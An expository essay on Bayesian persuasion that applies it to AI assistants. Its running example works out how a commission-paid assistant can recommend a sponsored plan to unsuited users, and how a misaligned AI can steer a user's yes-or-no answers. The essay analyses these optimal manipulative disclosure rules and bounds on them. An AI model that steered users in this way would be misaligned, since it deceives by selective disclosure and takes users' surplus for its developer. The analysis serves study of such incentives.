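# How a monopoly intermediary chooses what each side learns, and whether the theory applies to AI assistants and their users

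## An intermediary that chooses what each user learns: the basic terms

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory that asks how far one party can shape another person's decision by controlling what that person learns, without lying, paying or threatening. The name comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The theory assumes that the person applies this rule correctly and knows that the other party has its own interests. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a review of the field, lists applications to school grades, bank stress tests, medical research and police patrols. A newer application is to conversations between people and chatbots.

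Suppose an AI assistant advises a user on whether to buy a paid plan, such as a phone contract. The company that sells the plan sponsors it by paying the assistant's developer a fixed fee for each sale. The assistant has the plan's terms and a long record of the user's habits, so it can judge better than the user whether the plan is a good fit. The plan suits 30 out of every 100 users. Buying it would make each of those 30 better off by one unit and each of the other 70 worse off by one unit. Not buying changes nothing.

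### The vocabulary

In the theory, the developer is the *sender*, who controls what information goes out, and the user is the *receiver*, who sees that information and then acts. The *state* is the fact that determines which action is best, and the receiver doesn't know it. Here, the state is whether the plan suits this user. Before the assistant says anything, a user who knows only the overall figures puts the probability of a good fit at 0.3. This is the *prior*, which the sender and receiver share in the basic model. The user gains as much from a good fit as they lose from a bad one, so buying makes sense only if the probability of a good fit is at least 0.5, the user's *threshold*. At 0.3, the user doesn't buy and the developer earns nothing.

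A *disclosure rule* specifies which message the intermediary sends in each state, possibly with some randomness. In the literature it is also called a "signal", "experiment" or "information structure". For example, the assistant might recommend the plan to all 30 users it suits and to 10 of the other 70, picked at random, and tell the remaining 60 that the plan is not for them. A user who gets the recommendation knows that the plan suits 30 of the 40 recipients, so their probability of a good fit rises to 0.75. This revised probability, the *posterior*, is above the threshold, so all 40 buy.

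The developer has made 40 sales, compared with none if the assistant had said nothing and 30 if it had told every user the truth about their own case. Of the 100 users, 30 gained a unit and 10 lost one, for a net gain of 20 units. The *user surplus*, the average improvement over acting on the prior alone, is therefore 0.2 units per user. That is better than having no assistant but worse than the 0.3 units users would get from full disclosure, even though every user reasoned correctly. The developer can get more than 40 sales from this population.

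All this depends on *commitment*, which means that the sender fixes its disclosure rule before learning the state and keeps to it. In Kamenica's order of events, the sender picks a rule, the receiver sees the rule, chance determines the state and then the message, and the receiver acts after reading the message. The sender need not know the state at any point. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) give the example of a doctor who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient but can choose a test, and so choose how the result will depend on the illness. A developer is in much the same position. It trains the model and writes its instructions without meeting the individual user, and the model's messages then vary with facts that nobody at the company will see.

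The sender may also be able to recognise groups of users and treat them differently. Each such group is a *segment*, such as heavy callers or people new to the country. A *common rule* is a disclosure rule that is the same for every user. A *personalised rule* differs by user or by segment, and each user sees only their own messages. *Steering* means using recommendations or withholding information to move a user towards the option the sender prefers, and it can happen under either kind of rule.

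An *intermediary* stands between two sides of a market and controls what at least one side learns about the other. The developer in the example is an intermediary because the plan belongs to another company. If the developer were selling its own premium subscription, it would be a seller with an informative sales assistant. The arithmetic above would be the same, but there would be no third party whose payments or prices could change.

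### Persuasion, cheap talk and evidence

The developer earns more if it can commit the assistant to a rule, because without that commitment it would lose all 40 sales. Suppose no rule binds the assistant and it can say anything without penalty, a situation economists call *cheap talk*. If the word "recommended" made people buy, an assistant working for the fee would use it on all 100 users. Users can foresee this, so the word carries no information, their probability stays at 0.3, and nobody buys.

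Cheap talk can sometimes convey information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the original treatment, Crawford and Sobel (1982) let the state vary along a scale and found that the sender divides the scale into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth falls in. If the assistant is advising on how large a plan to buy, and the developer would like each user to take one slightly bigger than they need, users would not believe a precise figure but might believe "small", "medium" or "large". In the sponsored plan example, users would have no reason to believe even a rough report, because the developer wants the sale whatever the state.

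The other classic setting is the disclosure of *verifiable evidence*. Here the sender cannot fake anything but can hold things back. In the words of Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, the sender "can share nothing but the truth although she need not share the entire truth". Say the assistant can show a user their own call records next to the plan's prices. It will do so for the 30 whom the plan suits, since the proof brings a sale. The remaining 70 see no proof, conclude that there was none to show, and don't buy. Economists call this unravelling: silence becomes bad news, so the sender ends up revealing everything. The developer makes 30 sales, the same as under full disclosure. (Somewhat confusingly, the older name for these models is "persuasion games", and *What the Seller Won’t Tell You* (2008) uses it for sellers who give buyers verifiable information. They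 involve no commitment.)

Unravelling is fragile, though. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it can fail if the receiver is unsure whether the sender has any evidence, if disclosure is costly, or if the receiver is naive about what silence means. The first and last conditions seem quite plausible for an assistant. A user who doesn't know whether the assistant compared the call records has little reason to infer anything when it doesn't mention them.

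Kamenica and Gentzkow proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as in any other communication game with the same players, including these alternatives. The theory therefore gives an upper limit on what a developer could gain from users who reason correctly, even if the developer is not committed to anything.

The settings are also less distinct than they look. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a sender who publicly chooses how much to find out, learns the result in private, and may then conceal it but not falsify it. The possible outcomes are exactly the same as under full commitment. A developer would be in this position if it openly built its assistant to compute only a coarse "fit score" and could hide the score but not falsify it. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies an intermediate case, in which the sender has only a limited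 ability to misreport what it has learned.

Ali and colleagues go further and show that, in a broad class of problems, voluntary disclosure alone can come arbitrarily close to any outcome a committed sender could achieve. One of their conditions is that the sender never strictly gains from revealing everything. The sponsored plan example doesn't meet this condition, because a developer whose plan suits the user gains from proving it. A buyer facing a seller who sets the price does meet it, because a seller who learned exactly what the plan was worth to the buyer would charge that amount.

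### Where the theory came from

The mathematics dates from 1965 to 1968, when Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked under contract to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on the dynamics of arms-control negotiations. According to Kamenica, one worry was that the way the Americans negotiated over a series of conferences might reveal what was in their arsenal. Aumann and Maschler modelled this as two players who play the same game repeatedly, where only one of them knows which of two possible games it is. The informed player wants to exploit that knowledge, but every move that does so reveals some of it to the other player. Working out how much to reveal turns out to be the same kind of optimisation problem as choosing a disclosure rule. For about half a century the result stayed within the study of repeated games, and hardly anyone used it to analyse grades,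 ratings or advertisements.

*Optimal Information Disclosure* (Rayo and Segal, 2010) models a sender close to the intermediary of the running example, such as an internet advertising platform. Ads differ in how profitable they are to the platform and how relevant they are to the user, and the more profitable ads aren't always the more relevant ones. The platform typically earns most by partial disclosure, giving the same signal for relevant but less profitable ads ("baits") and profitable but less relevant ones ("switches").

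A calculation using the assumptions in Rayo and Segal's 2009 draft of the paper shows why. Relevance runs from 0 to 1, and a user clicks with a probability equal to the relevance they expect. Suppose one ad earns the platform $3 a click and has relevance 0.2, while another earns $1 a click and has relevance 0.8, and the two are equally common. If users can tell them apart, the platform makes 60 cents per showing on the first and 80 cents on the second, an average of 70 cents. If the platform gives both the same label, without saying anything false about either, users expect relevance 0.5 and click half the time, so the platform makes an average of $1 per showing. Users' surplus, as the draft measures it, falls from 0.17 to 0.125.

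Kamenica and Gentzkow developed the general theory and named it. In their best-known example, a prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must report the full result to a judge. The judge knows that only 30 percent of defendants are guilty, but a well-chosen investigation leads the judge to convict 60 percent of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow also gave a geometric method for finding the sender's best rule in any problem of this kind, and applied it to firms that decide how much a customer can learn from a test drive or a trial version.

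The problem can get harder with several receivers. If each user cares only about their own choice, and the developer's profits add up across users, the problem splits into a separate problem for each user. It does not split when receivers care about what the others do. Bergemann and Morris unified the work on such cases under the name *information design*. The name is a play on mechanism design, the branch of economics in which the designer writes the rules of the game and takes people's information as given. In information design, the game is fixed and the designer chooses who knows what. In one of Bergemann and Morris's examples, a government wants two firms to invest. If each firm gains when the other invests too, the government does best with a public message that both can see, but private messages work better if each firm loses when the other invests.

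### Informing buyers and informing sellers

So far the intermediary has been informing a buyer. The state is how well the product fits, the buyer's action is to buy or not, and the price is fixed. An intermediary can also inform sellers about buyers. The seller is then the receiver, the state is how much the plan is worth to a particular user, and the action is the price the seller sets.

A user deciding whether to buy is never worse off for learning more about the plan at a given price, but can easily lose when the seller learns more about them. If the seller knows that the plan is worth $30 a month to a user, it charges $30 and the user gains nothing from buying. Complete secrecy is not necessarily better for users, because a seller who knows nothing about them may set one high price and shut out everyone who values the plan less. A user who values the plan highly benefits when the seller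 sees them as part of a group in which most people would pay only a little.

The two directions also interact. Terstiege and Wasser (2018), in *Buyer-Optimal Robust Information Structures*, start from the observation that how well buyers learn their own valuation affects the price a monopolist charges. An assistant that makes its users more certain that they want the plan may therefore also raise its price. An assistant that shops on a user's behalf could also advise the user about the offer while giving the seller hints about how much the user would pay.

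### A developer's interests and a user's

Sales commissions are only one reason a developer's interests can differ from a user's. Advertising creates a similar conflict, which is harder to see in chat. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) observes that a single model both gives the advice and selects which products to highlight and how to describe them, so the user's trust in the answer extends to the sales pitch. Developers may also want users to spend more time with the assistant. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that designers have an "overriding incentive to maximize usage as a proxy for profit". This is easy to believe of a service funded by advertising, but less so of one that charges a flat subscription, where every extra message costs the developer money. The developer of a subscription service is instead tempted to save money by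 giving a shorter answer or using a cheaper model than the question deserves, without telling the user. Liability gives developers a reason to withhold information, since a frank answer about a drug dose may be very useful to the user but bring the developer only the risk of a lawsuit. Developers may also refuse requests to protect third parties. A developer that withholds instructions for breaking into someone else's account is acting against the wishes of the user who asked, but most people would want it to, so a conflict of interests does not by itself show that the developer is doing anything wrong.

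The theory of a monopoly intermediary describes this developer only if three conditions hold. First, users must have no other source for what the intermediary knows, which is doubtful when they can easily open a second assistant. Second, the developer must keep to a disclosure rule that users understand, but few users could say what rule their assistant follows. Third, users must draw the right conclusions from what the assistant tells them. Such users can lose on a particular purchase, as ten of the 40 buyers did, but on average the assistant cannot leave them worse off than acting on their prior beliefs would, because they could always ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that if persuasion systematically harms the people it is aimed at, limited rationality may play a part. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* applies the vocabulary of Bayesian persuasion to chatbots, but much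 of the influence it describes comes from fluency, a confident tone and flattery of what the user already believes. A user who knew the rule behind those cues would discount them. To the extent that the cues do persuade people, the theory no longer limits the developer's gains or guarantees that users are no worse off on average.

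## How a sender persuades one receiver

The assistant made 40 sales by recommending the sponsored plan to all 30 users it suits and to 10 of the other 70. The developer can sell more by extending the recommendation to more of the 70, but each extra bad recommendation makes the recommendation less credible to everyone who receives it, so at some point the users stop buying. The method in Kamenica and Gentzkow finds that point, and it works for any problem with one sender and one receiver.

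From here on, the user gains 0.5 from a good purchase and loses 0.5 from a bad one, half the earlier figures. This doesn't change anyone's decision, and it simplifies the arithmetic because a user who believes the plan suits them with probability p expects to gain p − 0.5 by buying. The developer earns 1 per sale.

### Posteriors must average to the prior

A disclosure rule can raise or lower a user's belief, but it cannot change the average belief. Under the 40-sale rule, 40 users end up with a belief of 0.75 and 60 with a belief of 0, so the average is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. The average equals the prior under every disclosure rule as long as users apply Bayes' rule, because a user who expects to be more optimistic after talking to the assistant should already be more optimistic.

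The developer therefore can't make all its users keener on the plan. It can only choose how their posteriors spread out around the average of 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only restriction, since some disclosure rule produces any set of posteriors whose average is the prior. In the rule they construct, the probability of sending a message in a given state is the posterior probability of that state after the message, multiplied by the overall probability of the message and divided by the prior probability of the state.

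This makes the problem much smaller, because the developer can look for the spread of posteriors that serves it best instead of searching through every possible wording, test and degree of vagueness.

### The concave closure

To answer that, the developer needs to know what each posterior is worth to it. A user with a posterior below 0.5 doesn't buy the plan and brings in 0, and a user at 0.5 or above buys it and brings in 1, so the graph of the developer's payoff is a single step. In other problems, as Kamenica points out, the posterior affects the sender's payoff in two ways. It determines what the receiver does, and it also gives the probability of each state when the receiver does it. The second would matter if, for example, the developer had to return its fee whenever an unsuited user cancelled.

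If the developer splits its users between two posteriors, its average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two points on the graph. The 40-sale rule uses the line from (0, 0) to (0.75, 1), which has a height of 0.4 at the prior of 0.3. The line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) is steeper and has a height of 0.6 there, the maximum for any such line.

Repeating this for every possible prior traces out the *concave closure* of the payoff function, which is the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph, like a string pulled tight over the top. Concave means that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes above it. For the plan, the closure equals twice the prior until it reaches 1 at a prior of 0.5, and then stays flat. Its height at the actual prior is the most the sender can earn from any disclosure rule, and its distance above the graph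 at that prior is what the sender gains by persuading. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, traces the technique to Aumann and Maschler.

You can read the answer off a graph only when the state has two or three possible values, but the result also holds when there are more.

### The best rule for the sponsored plan

The best line ends at posteriors of 0 and 0.5, which must occur with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 to average 0.3. Under the recipe, the assistant recommends the plan with probability 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 1 when it suits the user and 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7 when it doesn't. Out of 100 users, all 30 whom the plan suits get the recommendation, and so do 30 of the other 70. Anyone who gets it knows the plan has a 50% chance of suiting them, which is just enough to make them buy.

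| Unsuited users who get the recommendation (of 70) | Probability of a good fit, given a recommendation | Sales per 100 users | User surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full disclosure) | 1 | 30 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 30 (best for the developer) | 0.50 | 60 | 0 |
| 31 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 (no information) | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Under the developer's best rule, 30 buyers gain 0.5 each and 30 lose 0.5 each, so total user surplus is 0, the same as if none of them had opened the assistant. The assistant uses a lot of accurate information about the users, but the developer keeps all of the benefit.

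This is the prosecutor example from the 2011 paper with new labels: the user is the judge, "suits" is "guilty" and "buy" is "convict".

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of the solution are quite general. First, a receiver who takes the action the sender likes least is certain that it is the right one. If the assistant ever told a suited user not to buy, the developer could change that message to a recommendation, which would add a sale and make recommendations more credible. "This plan isn't for you" is therefore completely reliable advice from this assistant, and its only errors are recommendations to unsuited users. Second, the users who do buy are only just willing to. If they were any more willing, the developer could have the assistant recommend the plan to more unsuited users, and those who got the recommendation would still buy.

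The theory assumes that a user who is exactly indifferent will buy. That assumption is harmless, because a developer that didn't trust it could recommend the plan to 29 unsuited users and still make 59 sales. But the table also shows that recommending the plan to one unsuited user too many loses every sale. A developer that was unsure of its users' threshold, or that faced several groups with different thresholds, would therefore have to decide how much margin to leave.

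### From messages to recommendations

A real assistant can say many things about a phone plan, but the theory needs only two messages, "buy" and "don't buy". The assistant can replace all the messages after which the user would buy with a single "buy" message. A user who would buy after hearing any one of the original messages will also buy when told only that one of them applies, so sales stay the same in every state.

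The rule must then satisfy *obedience*, which Bergemann and Morris define as the requirement that a receiver who knows the rule wants to follow each recommendation. Both the sender's payoff and the obedience conditions are sums of probabilities multiplied by fixed numbers. That makes the whole thing a *linear programme*, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves routinely. If x is the probability of a recommendation when the plan suits the user and y is the probability when it doesn't, the developer's problem is to:

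- maximise 0.3x + 0.7y (sales),
- subject to 0.3x × 0.5 − 0.7y × 0.5 ≥ 0 (users who get the recommendation don't lose by buying),
- with x and y both between 0 and 1.

The second line limits y to at most 3x/7, so the answer is x = 1 and y = 3/7, as before. The other obedience condition is that users who hear "don't buy" must not want to buy. It holds automatically here because these users were unwilling to buy to begin with.

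The developer's own payoff appears only in the first line. Bergemann and Morris stress that obedience alone determines which outcomes are possible, and the sender then picks its favourite. For the plan, the possible pairs (x, y) form a triangle with corners at no recommendations, full disclosure and the developer's best rule. If the developer also cared about its users and added their surplus, weighted by w, to its own income, each recommendation to an unsuited user would bring it 1 − 0.5w. That is positive for any weight below 2, so with these numbers a developer that valued its users' gains as much as its own would still choose the rule that leaves them with nothing. Above 2 it would switch directly to full disclosure, so a small increase in the developer's concern for users might not make the assistant any more honest.

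*Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) gives the example of a financial adviser who cares only about long-term returns and an investor who cares only about short-term ones. The investor chooses between two stocks, each of which is independently a dud, a solid performer or a volatile one, with equal probability. In the short term a dud returns 0, a solid stock slightly more than 1 and a volatile stock 2, but only a solid stock is worth anything in the long run. If the adviser reveals everything, the investor picks a volatile stock whenever there is one and ends up with a solid stock a third of the time, the same as if the adviser reveals nothing. The adviser does best by recommending the solid stock when there is exactly one and otherwise picking at random, which raises the figure to five ninths, the highest possible. The investor follows the recommendation because the recommended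 stock has a very slightly higher expected short-term return. A more patient investor would welcome this advice, but the mathematics is the same as for the commission-seeking developer.

Finding the best rule can be hard when there are many options. Dughmi and Xu's linear programme has a variable for every combination of state and action. An assistant that compares 20 plans, each of which could be a poor, fair or good fit, faces 3^20 states, or about 3.5 billion. If the plans are independent and all have the same odds, the exact answer can still be computed quickly. If the odds differ, even computing the sender's best payoff is #P-hard, which in practice makes it infeasible for large problems. But Dughmi and Xu also give a fast method, based on sampling states, that comes close to the best payoff as long as receivers will follow a recommendation that is nearly the best for them, so the difficulty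 does little to protect users.

### When the sender gains from persuasion

The sender gains whenever the concave closure lies above the payoff graph at the prior. For the plan, that means any prior above 0 and below 0.5, where users are too sceptical to buy without more information. If the plan suited 60 users in 100, all 100 would buy without any information, so the developer would earn the most by having the assistant disclose nothing. Full disclosure would spare 40 users a bad purchase and be worth 0.2 per user, but the developer would lose 40 sales.

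Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a test that doesn't need a graph. The sender cannot gain from persuasion if it could learn nothing that it would want to pass on. It can gain if such information exists and the receiver isn't exactly indifferent between two actions at the prior. The sender then reveals the good news some of the time, and the rest of the time the receiver becomes slightly more pessimistic but acts as they would have anyway.

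Whether the sender wants to reveal everything or nothing depends on the shape of the payoff curve. If the curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, spreading beliefs out raises the average payoff, so full disclosure is best. If it is concave, spreading them out lowers the average, so disclosing nothing is best. In one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's applications, a lobbyist can commission a study for a politician, who will set policy at the level the evidence suggests is right. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average of the right level and some fixed extreme. If the right level has more than half the weight, the lobbyist should commission a fully revealing study, and if it has less than half, no study at all. It doesn't matter how extreme the fixed policy is. Slanted studies are never the best choice in this model. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if industries keep paying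 for them, the audience may not be fully rational, the sponsors may be able to doctor the results, or the payoffs may differ from the ones assumed.

The sponsored plan's step-shaped payoff is neither convex nor concave, so the best rule mixes the two kinds of user. The same thing happens when suitability is a matter of degree. Suppose each user has a fit score between 0 and 1, all scores are equally likely, and a user buys if their expected score is at least 0.7. Full disclosure sells the plan to the 30 percent of users with scores above 0.7. Jia, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Persuasion by Parts*, give the general solution, which is to send one message to everyone above a cutoff, chosen so that their average score just reaches the threshold. Here the cutoff is 0.4, because scores between 0.4 and 1 average 0.7. Sales double to 60 percent, and the buyers' gains and losses again cancel out. Kamenica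 and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who tells some customers that the car is wrong for them and becomes more credible with the rest.

A developer can be less able to persuade even a single user if no part of its system has access to the whole state. Jia and colleagues study senders whose information comes from separate sources that each report on their own piece. Suppose the plan's value to a user is the sum of a calls part and a data part, each independently worth +1 or −2 with equal probability, and that the user buys if the expected total is at least 0. An assistant with access to both parts can recommend the plan unless both are bad. The three remaining cases are equally likely and worth +2, −1 and −1, which average 0, so 75 percent of users buy. If one system has access only to the calls part and another only to the data part, and neither has the other's information, they can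 sell to at most 60 percent of users, still far more than the 25 percent who would buy under full disclosure.

The other is what the user already knows. Bergemann and Morris add this to an investment example, and the same calculation works for the plan. Suppose the user has a hunch about whether the plan suits them and has told the assistant what it is. The hunch is right with probability q. If q is 0.6, even a favourable hunch raises the user's probability that the plan suits them to only 0.39. They wouldn't buy on the hunch alone, and the developer still sells to 60 in 100. If q is 0.8, the 38 users with a favourable hunch put the probability at 0.63 and buy anyway. The plan suits only 6 of the 62 with an unfavourable hunch, which supports 12 more sales, for a total of 50. The hunch makes no difference to sales until it is right more than 70 percent of the time, because only then would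 it change what the user does without help.

### Many questions, and an AI that wants the answer "1"

People usually ask an assistant about more than one thing. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies how much a user can benefit from a misaligned AI when there are n yes-or-no questions, each with a true answer of 0 or 1. The AI sees all the true answers, while the user knows only how likely each combination of answers is. The user wants to get as many answers right as possible, but the AI wants the user to answer "1" as often as possible, whether or not it is true. As usual, the AI commits to a disclosure rule.

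With one question, this is the sponsored plan on a different scale, where "1" means "buy". A user who relies on the prior never buys and is right 70 times in 100. Under the developer's best rule, the user is right about the 30 good purchases and the 40 rejections, which is also 70 times in 100.

Let R0 be the number of questions the user expects to get right from the prior alone, and R the number the user expects to get right when the AI uses a rule that is best for itself. Yachbes and Tardos prove that R is at most (n + R0)/2. Their proof uses S, the expected number of questions the user answers with "1", and P, the expected number whose true answer is 1.

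1. Take one question and add the user's point for a right answer to the AI's point for a "1". If the true answer is 1, the total is at most 2. If the true answer is 0, the total is exactly 1, because either the user answers 0 and scores or answers 1 and the AI scores. Over all the questions, then, R + S ≤ n + P.

2. The AI can always do the following. It draws a second set of answers at random from the prior and shows it to the user next to the true set, without indicating which is which. Both are equally likely to be the truth, so the user is willing to answer "1" wherever at least one of the sets has a 1. For a question whose true answer is 1 with probability p, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = p + p(1 − p). The user's chance of getting that question wrong unaided is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and p(1 − p) is at least half of that. Adding up the questions gives S ≥ P + (n −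 R0)/2, and the AI's best rule must do at least as well.

3. Combining the two, R ≤ n + P − S ≤ n − (n − R0)/2 = (n + R0)/2.

The user would expect to make n − R0 mistakes alone, so the result means that an AI pursuing its own ends will remove at most half of them. Anyone can expect to get at least half of a set of yes-or-no questions right by choosing the likelier answer to each, so R is at most 3/2 times R0.

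The user may well gain much less. If the answers are independent of one another, the user gains nothing, because the AI can apply the sponsored plan rule to each question separately and leave the user no better off on any of them. With ten independent questions, each with a 0.3 chance that the answer is 1, the user expects to get seven right with or without the AI, but the AI raises the average number of "1" answers the user gives from zero to six. Weak dependence helps the user only a little. If every combination of answers has at least 90 percent of the probability it would have under independence, the user of a ten-question assistant gains at most one extra right answer.

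Stronger correlation helps the user because the AI sends a single message about all the questions. The AI may want to obscure the answer to one question by sending the same message for several sets of answers, but the sets it can combine this way may share answers to other questions, which the user then learns. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-question case in which only six sets of answers are possible. One of the AI's messages in effect tells the user that the truth is either 100101 or 100110. The user now knows the first four answers for certain, replies "1" to the last two, and gets five of the six right.

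Over all the messages in this example, the user expects 3.9 right answers, compared with 3.1 from the prior alone, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The AI gets five "1" answers on average, which a linear programming argument shows is the maximum. It would have got 5.8 if the questions had been independent with the same individual odds. The AI therefore loses 0.8 to correlation, and the user gains the same amount. The largest possible ratio must be above 5/4, but its exact value between 39/31 and 3/2 is an open question.

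The user can get at most (n + R0)/2. Despite the word "guarantees" in the paper's title, this upper bound does not guarantee the user any gain. It is also generous, because when several rules are equally good for the AI, R refers to the one that is best for the user, and the AI has no reason to choose that one. The user is guaranteed only R0, which they could get by ignoring the AI. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves the same minimum for the particular kind of biased receiver it studies. When the questions are independent, the AI's best rule gives the user exactly R0.

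## One disclosure rule for everyone, or a different rule for each group

The developer's 60-sale rule makes users only just willing to buy, so a user who needed even slightly more convincing would never buy. Real users differ in how much convincing they need, and a developer that can tell them apart may want to advise them differently.

Suppose half the users are *trusting* and, as before, buy the plan if it has at least a 0.5 probability of suiting them. The other half are *cautious* and buy only if that probability is at least 0.75. The plan suits 30 out of every 100 users in each group. A user with threshold t gains 1 − t from a plan that suits them and loses t from one that doesn't, so buying at probability p is worth p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. Trusting users still gain or lose 0.5. Cautious users gain 0.25 from a good purchase and lose 0.75 from a bad one, perhaps because they are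 on a tight budget and couldn't easily get out of a contract. Trusting users reason as correctly as cautious ones.

### The phone plan with two groups

With personalised rules, the developer chooses the best rule for each group separately. Trusting users get the 60-sale rule, and cautious users get the earlier 40-sale rule, whose recommendations have exactly the 0.75 probability of a good fit that these users need. Sales average 50 per 100 users. Everyone who buys is exactly at their threshold, so neither group gets any surplus.

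Trusting users get worse advice. If the plan doesn't suit them, they have a three in seven chance of being told that it does, compared with one in seven for cautious users. Two people with identical call records can get opposite advice because one is easier to persuade.

Under a common rule, the developer must set one standard for everyone. If it aims at 0.5, 60 in 100 trusting users buy but the cautious ones ignore the recommendation, so average sales are 30 in 100. If it aims at 0.75, 40 in 100 users in each group buy. The payoff graph now has two steps, one up to a half at 0.5 and another up to 1 at 0.75. The concave closure starts with the steepest line from the origin to the graph, which meets it at the top of the second step, so the developer does best by aiming at 0.75.

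| Rule | Sales per 100 trusting users | Sales per 100 cautious users | Average sales | Surplus of a trusting user | Surplus of a cautious user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised rules | 60 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Common rule aimed at 0.75 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Common rule aimed at 0.5 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The trusting users gain 0.1 each from the common rule because they get advice good enough for the cautious users, who demand more. The cautious users gain nothing under either rule, since the developer gives them just enough information to make them buy. The trusting users' gain is still less than the 0.15 they would each get from full disclosure.

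This protection depends on how many cautious users there are. If they make up a share c of all users, aiming at 0.5 sells to 0.6(1 − c) of the population and aiming at 0.75 sells to 0.4. The higher standard sells at least as much when 0.4 ≥ 0.6(1 − c), or when c is at least one third. Below that share, the developer designs its advice only for trusting users, and no user gets any surplus. A ban on personalised rules would then reduce the developer's sales without making any user better off.

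For any two thresholds above the prior, a lower one t₁ and a higher one t₂, the more demanding group protects other users only if it makes up at least 1 − t₁/t₂ of all users. This minimum share doesn't depend on the prior. A higher t₂ gives the other users more protection but raises the share required. If the cautious users needed a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.75, they would have to be at least four ninths of the population instead of one third, and a trusting user's surplus would then be about 0.13 instead of 0.1.

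Thresholds can also vary across a range. Jia and colleagues treat such a population as a single receiver whose probability of acting at each posterior equals the share of users who would act. Suppose thresholds are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Nobody buys at 0.5, half buy at 0.75 and everybody buys at 1, so the graph is flat and then rises in a straight line. Because the graph is convex, the developer's best common rule is full disclosure, which produces 30 sales per 100 users. Personalised rules would produce about 42 sales and leave users with no gain, so in this population the assistant discloses everything only because the developer can't treat users differently.

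### When a common rule leaves everyone uninformed

In the phone plan example, personalisation never helps a user, because the developer wants everyone to buy and the users who are hardest to convince raise the quality of the advice. Other users can lower it. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares providers that can set a different rule for each user with providers that must apply one public rule to all. The first kind represents chatbots that remember and profile their account holders, and the second represents models that anyone can download or use anonymously. Most of the paper's results concern markets with several providers, but one proof uses an example with a single provider.

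A locked account fits this abstract example well. An assistant knows which of two methods will unlock the account, but to the user each is equally likely to work. The user gets a payoff of 1 from trying the right method, 0 from trying the wrong one and 2/3 from doing nothing. Guessing has an expected payoff of 1/2, so without more information the user does nothing.

At first there is one user, and the provider's payoff is half of the user's, so the provider reveals the right method and the user gets 1. Then a second user arrives with the same preferences, but the provider wants this user to do nothing. The first user could be an account's owner, for example, and the second a thief. The provider now gets 1/4 if the first user picks the right method, 1/6 if the first user does nothing, and a further 1/2 if the second user does nothing.

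Under a common rule, the two users see the same messages and want the same thing, so they respond the same way. If the provider reveals nothing, both do nothing and its payoff is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. If it reveals everything, its payoff is 1/4. Partial disclosure doesn't help, because if users try a method with probability p, the provider gets at most p/4 + (1 − p) × 2/3, which is below 2/3 for any p above zero. So the provider tells the users nothing, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

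With personalised rules, the provider can reveal the method to the first user and say nothing to the second. It gets 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, and the first user is back to 1.

| Rule | Provider | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule, everything revealed | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Common rule, nothing revealed (the provider's choice) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Personalised rules | 3/4 | 1 | 2/3 |

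Requiring a common rule here would hurt the first user and the provider without helping the second user. Forcing the provider to reveal everything would help the second user, but most people wouldn't want that if the second user is a thief.

Collina and colleagues constructed this example to show that a new user can destroy the advantages existing users had, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are. But the result doesn't depend on finely chosen weights. The provider gives equal weight to its original payoff and to keeping the second user inactive. Repeating the arithmetic with other weights shows that the provider does better by staying silent than by disclosing whenever the second goal has more than one seventh of the total weight.

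The two examples differ in what the sender wants from the other group. Cautious phone users have to learn more before the developer can sell to them, and under a common rule trusting users benefit from that information too. In the locked account example, the provider wants the second user to know less, so a common rule leaves the first user less informed as well.

### When the developer can't see who is cautious

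Personalised rules require the developer to know each user's threshold. If it doesn't, it could ask users or let them choose among several rules. Suppose the assistant had a "relaxed" setting that used the rule for trusting users and a "strict" setting that used the rule for cautious ones. Trusting users get no surplus from the relaxed setting but 0.1 from the strict one, so everybody would choose strict. The developer would be back to 40 sales, as under its best common rule.

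It could try to redesign the menu to make the strict setting less attractive to trusting users. Suppose that, out of 100 users, the strict setting recommends the plan to only 15 of the 30 it suits, along with 5 others, while the relaxed setting recommends it to all 30 and to 20 others. Trusting users now get a surplus of 0.05 from either setting, so they are willing to choose relaxed, and 50 in 100 of them buy. Cautious users wouldn't act on a relaxed recommendation, which is right only 60% of the time, but they will act on a strict one, so 20 in 100 of them buy.

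The developer doesn't need a menu to get this result. A common rule with three messages would do the same:

- "strongly recommended", for 15 users the plan suits and 5 it doesn't;
- "recommended", for the other 15 it suits and 15 it doesn't;
- "not for you", for the remaining 50.

Cautious users buy only if they get the strong recommendation, and trusting users buy if they get either recommendation, so sales are 20 and 50, as before. With groups of equal size, the average is 35, which is worse for the developer than aiming at 0.75.

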